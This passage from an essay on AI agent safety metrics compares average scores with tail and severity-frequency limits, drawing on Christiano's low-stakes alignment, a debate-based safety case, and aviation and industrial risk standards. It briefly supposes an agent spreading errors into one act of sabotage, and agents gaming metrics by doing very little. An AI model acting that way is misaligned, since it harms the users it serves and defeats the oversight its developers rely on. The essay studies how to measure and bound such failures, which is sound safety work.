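| High severity | 1% | 0% |
| Safety score | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Rabanser and colleagues cite Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981) for defining risk as the product of probability and consequence. But Kaplan and Garrick call the definition "probability times consequence" misleading, because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They prefer "probability *and* consequence", and define risk as the whole curve that gives the probability of each level of damage or worse, not the curve's mean. The first three rows of the table are a simple version of such a curve. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, likewise describes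 risk by the probability distribution of outcomes.

Rabanser and colleagues also report the two factors of the product separately, which distinguishes these two agents. But the severity factor is an average over the tasks with violations, so extra mild violations improve it. An agent with one severe violation scores 0 on this factor, but it would score 0.675 if it also committed nine mild ones in other tasks. The researchers' chart of violations by severity level avoids this problem. In their summary of the paper, they say they are still working on how to measure safety.

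A defender of expected value would say that the weights are wrong, since a severe violation counts only four times as much as a mild one. If it counted 1,000 times as much, the two agents' average harm per task would be 10 and 0.04, so the average would clearly distinguish them.

Giving severe violations more weight makes the average harder to estimate, though. Suppose an agent commits a severe violation once in 10,000 tasks, and each one has a weight of 1,000. The expected harm from these violations is 0.1 per task. In a test of 100 tasks, there is a 99% chance that none will occur, and the estimate will then be zero. If one does occur, the estimate will be 10, a hundred times too high. So even a tester who only wants to know the expected harm has to measure the rate of severe violations.

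This reply doesn't refute the objection in principle. If developers had accurate probabilities and the right weight for each harm, expected harm would be enough, without a separate limit on the tail. The argument for tail metrics is that developers rarely have either. Some philosophers also question expected utility theory itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists imprecise probabilities, goods that have no common measure, and aversion to risk among the main challenges to the theory.

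CVaR on the same severity scale doesn't always separate the two agents in the table either, since both average 0.25 over the worst 4% of tasks. A separate limit on how often severe violations occur avoids this problem, because it requires a definition of "severe" but not a decision about how many mild violations equal a severe one.

### Low stakes and high stakes

Paul Christiano's *low stakes alignment* (2021) defines a low-stakes setting as one where only the AI's average behaviour over a long period matters, because no handful of choices is important by itself. The AI may behave badly for a while when its inputs change, but its developers keep training it on the new data. If no small number of decisions can do much damage, the total harm from these periods is small.

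The formal version compares the AI with an aligned one, meaning one that does what its developers intend. Let U_t(y) be the expected value of the future if the AI produces output y at step t and behaves like the aligned AI from then on. The loss from a single decision is then

U_t(aligned AI's output) − U_t(actual output)

Since U_t already assumes good behaviour afterwards, the total loss over T decisions is the sum of these single losses. Let ρ be the most that one decision can change U_t, and let k be the delay, in decisions, before the developers can train the AI on what has happened. The goal is a total loss of order

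ρ × k × √T

Dividing by T gives an average loss of order ρk/√T per decision, which shrinks the longer the AI is used. With ρ = 1 and k = 100, and ignoring constant factors, this average falls from 1 after 10,000 decisions to 0.01 after 100 million. But if a single decision can cause a loss of ten million, the formula gives an average of 100,000 per decision even after 100 million decisions. Christiano points out that the bound is meaningful only if ρk, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

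Such a bound has been proved for standard training methods only when the loss is convex. Christiano expects neural networks to behave similarly, but his reasons are heuristic.

A low-stakes setting can still be dangerous. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. An AI could do enormous harm there if people didn't understand the steps. Average performance is therefore enough in such a setting only if the score measures what people care about.

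*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It sketches a structured argument that the agent would be safe in a particular setting. The agent runs in a data centre with no outside connection, where it receives a question, works for about 12 hours and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. In training, two AI systems debate whether an answer is right, and a simulated human judge decides who wins. If this works, the agent makes errors in at most a small fraction ε of cases, and continued training during use keeps the fraction that low.

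A low error rate alone doesn't make an agent safe, because its errors might all contribute to one act of sabotage. Buhl and colleagues can't predict which errors their training will miss, so they assume that each one is as harmful as possible. They ask how many bad actions it would take to cause an unacceptable outcome. If the agent takes 10,000 actions between resets with an error rate of 0.1%, about ten of them will be bad. That is tolerable if a disaster requires 100 bad actions, but not if it requires only one.

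The developers check the finished paper more strictly than the individual actions. A checking model debates it several times, and the developers use it only if it passes every debate. If a false paper had an independent 10% chance of passing each debate, it would pass five in a row once in 100,000 attempts. In practice, the debates may not be independent, because the same persuasive flaw might get through all five.

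Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind yet. They also say that their claim about continued training doesn't hold in a high-stakes setting, because even a few errors could do great harm before retraining corrects them. Developers would then need evidence that the agent won't misbehave later after behaving well in training. A reader later argued in a comment on Christiano's post that existing techniques have largely solved the low-stakes problem. If that is right, most of the remaining danger is in the settings where an average isn't enough.

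### Failures that harm nobody

A drop in performance harms nobody if it happens in a sandbox (a closed test environment), and a test before release can keep the bad checkpoint from users. Suppose the developer releases a checkpoint only if it succeeds in at least 16 of 20 attempts. About 96% of checkpoints with a true success rate of 90% will pass, compared with fewer than 1% of those at 50%. For an agent that learns only before release, a test like this may matter more than any measure of its learning curve. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that companies consider setting reliability thresholds for the move from sandbox to real use, as aviation requires certification before service.

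The test would almost never stop a checkpoint that fails once in 1,000 attempts, however bad the failure. A sandbox may also fail to contain what an agent does, and some of OpenAI's reported incidents happened while the company was testing models.

An agent that learns in use has no single moment of release. The developer could test every update, but testing takes time that the agent would otherwise spend working. In Wang and colleagues' robot fleet, one round of tea took three to five minutes, so a test of 20 rounds would take about 80 minutes of robot time. Forty-five such tests would have used all 60 hours of robot experience in the online stage. Tests on a real counter can also cause real spills.

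For such an agent, the speed of correction matters as much as the size of the drop. Suppose a bad update spoils half the boxes on a line that packs 1,000 in a ten-hour day. The company loses about 50 boxes if it notices and restores the old version within an hour, but 3,500 if it takes a week. Reversing the update quickly reduces k in Christiano's formula and so makes the setting lower-stakes, but only for harms that the company can detect and that stop when the old version returns.

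### When the mean and the tail improve together

Learners A and B have the same mean but different worst scores, so the mean doesn't determine the tail. A developer still needs to know how often the two diverge in practice, because if they nearly always improve together, the mean is an accurate guide to the tail and is easy to measure.

There is some evidence that agents that do better on average also do better in the tail. In Bates and colleagues' simpler network simulator, the mean and the tail ranked all five rewards in the same order. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, the most capable model from each provider violated the fewest rules, and most violations were of low or medium severity.

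If an agent's scores are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of its worst 5% is μ − 2.06σ. Among agents with the same σ, the mean is a good guide because the agent with the best mean also has the best tail. When σ differs, the ranking can reverse. An agent with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.05 has a tail average of about 0.80, while one with a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.10 has a tail average of about 0.71. An increase of 0.01 in the standard deviation is enough to cancel a gain of 0.02 in the mean.

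The mean is therefore most useful for comparing agents whose means are far apart. A developer choosing between final candidates usually compares agents with similar means, and which one is safer can then depend on the spread, as it did for Singh and colleagues' survival-game agents. In Bates and colleagues' MiniCAGE simulator, the reward that produced the best mean also produced a worse tail than the standard reward.

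Even when average and tail behavior improve together, the tail may not improve enough. If a new model commits severe violations half as often per task but handles ten times as many tasks, it will commit five times as many severe violations.

### Noise, gaming and impossible standards

Tail estimates are noisy, and small samples prove little about rare failures. The estimates also depend on the rules, as in Yardımcı and Çoğurcu's robot study, where the counts of lost tasks differed.

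These problems limit what a good result can show, but they matter less when the result is bad. Two severe failures in 1,000 attempts may give only an imprecise estimate of the failure rate, but they are enough to stop the release of an agent whose permitted rate is one in 100,000.

Developers can also make tail metrics look better than they should, deliberately or not. Testing less often or leaving out a collapsed run raises the measured minimum, which developers can prevent by setting the rules for testing and excluding runs in advance. An agent can also avoid nearly all violations by doing very little, like the simulated cars that had no violations because they hardly drove. Requiring good average performance as well prevents this.

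When failures are too rare to count, *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) proposes measuring the failure rate on examples designed to cause failures, and how hard it is to find a new example that causes one. A developer could train an agent to pass a fixed set of such examples without making it much safer. The second measure is harder to game in this way, but it depends on the searcher's skill and effort.

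Every system fails a worst-case standard that counts all possible outcomes, however improbable. A language model that samples its words gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, including the most harmful text anyone could write. The standard would therefore rate all such models, and human employees too, as equally bad.

Kaplan and Garrick answer a related objection to a large study of nuclear reactor safety. Critics said they would never trust its results because no list of possible accidents can be complete. Kaplan and Garrick accept that the list is incomplete, but reply that this is no reason to reject reactors in particular, since any alternative has unlisted risks too. They suggest adding a category for everything nobody has thought of, and estimating its probability from the available evidence, including the fact that no such accident has happened yet.

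Their reply works best if the alternatives are about equally well understood. People have run call centres for decades, so probably few kinds of accident there are still unknown. An assessment of a new kind of agent with a month of experience should allow for more unknown accidents, even if the agent's list of known failures is shorter.

### Frequency limits by severity

Engineers in aviation and heavy industry have long sorted failures into classes by severity and set a maximum frequency for each class, rather than judging safety by the plain average or the unrestricted worst case. The table shows the classes in *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance on aircraft systems from the US Federal Aviation Administration.

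| Class | Effect on people | Highest average frequency per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion |

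The limit becomes 100 times stricter with each step up in severity, while the weight in Rabanser and colleagues' score only doubles. The two scales cover different harms, but the contrast shows how much a narrow scale can understate the worst class.

The limit of one in a billion comes from the Concorde programme in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted fewer than one per ten million hours from all systems together. They assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways to fail catastrophically, and divided this limit equally among them.

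Nobody can confirm such a rate by flying, because it would take about three billion flight hours without a failure. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of separate parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

Besides setting a numerical limit, the FAA requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable, apart from narrow exceptions such as physically implausible failures. Meeting the limit isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. Several failures count as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. A company that uses one copy of a language model to check another would have trouble showing this, since both copies may make the same mistake on the same input.

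Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says that industrial sites should impose on a member of the public at most a 1-in-10,000 chance of death per year. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* also treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. HSE derived this second limit from a group of installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risk government ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements. The limit is based on a political judgement about one place, and HSE warns that it may not suit very different risks.

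The limit applies to a whole site under one company's control, so a company can't meet it by assessing each storage tank separately. But it does not cap the total risk across the country. If 1,000 sites were all exactly at the limit, there would be an accident of this size about every five years. Similarly, a limit on each copy of an AI agent would not cap the total risk if a company ran a million copies.

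Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object to limits of this kind. They discuss a line that gives the highest tolerable frequency of accidents with n or more deaths. A system passes if its own curve stays below the line everywhere, so the result depends only on the point where the curve comes closest to the line. If the limit is 1/n per year, a system that kills 100 people once a century is exactly at the limit and causes an average of one death a year. A system whose curve follows the line up to 100 deaths is also exactly at the limit, but it causes about 5.2 deaths a year.

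Their other objection is that the verdicts can be inconsistent when systems are combined. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give an example with the same limit. One system kills ten people once in ten years, and another kills 100 once in 100 years, so each is exactly at its limit. The limit for the pair should be twice as high, 2/n. Together they have 0.11 accidents a year with ten or more deaths, which is only 55% of the limit of 0.2. An operator who had the two assessed as one could make every accident about 80% more frequent and still pass.

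Evans and Verlander instead recommend minimising expected harm, which always gives consistent results when systems are combined. This brings back the problem of relying on prices and poorly estimated extremes. HSE says its method has drawbacks but has proved helpful when used sensibly.

### A mean target with tail limits

A decision rule can use both. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* defines its problem in this form: a model should do well on an average measure while avoiding a defined kind of catastrophe. With several classes of severity, the rule could be:

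choose the agent with the highest mean score M, provided that M ≥ m and u_j ≤ L_j for every class j

Here m is the lowest acceptable mean, L_j is the highest acceptable rate of failures in class j, and u_j is the highest rate that the test results don't rule out at 95% confidence. Each rate is the mean of a value that is 1 when such a failure happens and 0 otherwise. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) describes catastrophes this way, as a penalty of 1 at the end of an attempt. The rule therefore still uses averages, but it keeps a separate one for each class so that good performance can't offset a severe failure.

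Suppose a company wants an agent to handle 100,000 refund requests a month. It requires the agent to resolve at least 90% of requests, with at most one moderate error per 1,000 requests and one severe error per 10,000. It tests three agents on 30,000 simulated requests each.

| Agent | Requests resolved | Moderate errors found (highest rate not ruled out) | Severe errors found (highest rate not ruled out) | Result |
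|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95% | 10 (0.57 per 1,000) | 2 (2.1 per 10,000) | Fails the severe limit |
| Q | 92% | 20 (0.97 per 1,000) | 0 (1.0 per 10,000) | Passes |
| R | 85% | 1 (0.16 per 1,000) | 0 (1.0 per 10,000) | Fails the mean target |

Under the rule, the company chooses Q. Agent P's observed rate of severe errors, 0.67 per 10,000, is below the limit, but two errors in 30,000 requests are also consistent with a true rate of twice the limit. If P kept making severe errors at the observed rate, the company would need about 300,000 test requests to show that P meets the limit.

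The limits should follow from the total harm the company can accept. A limit of one severe error per 10,000 requests would allow ten a month. If the company can accept only one a month, the limit has to be one in 100,000, and to pass, an agent would have to handle about 300,000 test requests without a severe error.

If no agent passes, the company can keep its limit on severe errors and add human review. Suppose employees must approve every large refund, and they catch 90% of severe errors. A limit of one severe error in 10,000 requests for the whole process then allows the agent one in 1,000. About 3,000 test requests without a severe error would be enough to show that the agent meets this limit. The company would also have to check that employees catch 90%, since the worst errors may be the hardest to notice.

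The rule still treats an agent just inside a limit the same as one far below it. The company can reduce this problem by ranking the passing agents by mean score minus the priced harm of their remaining errors. The prices then matter less, because the limits have already removed the agents with the most dangerous tails.

If the agent keeps learning from customers, these results apply only to the version the company tested. The company could test each update and keep the last version that passed as a backup. But suppose an update passes the tests but raises the rate of severe errors to one in 100. At about 3,300 requests a day, about 33 customers would suffer a severe error if the company took a day to notice.
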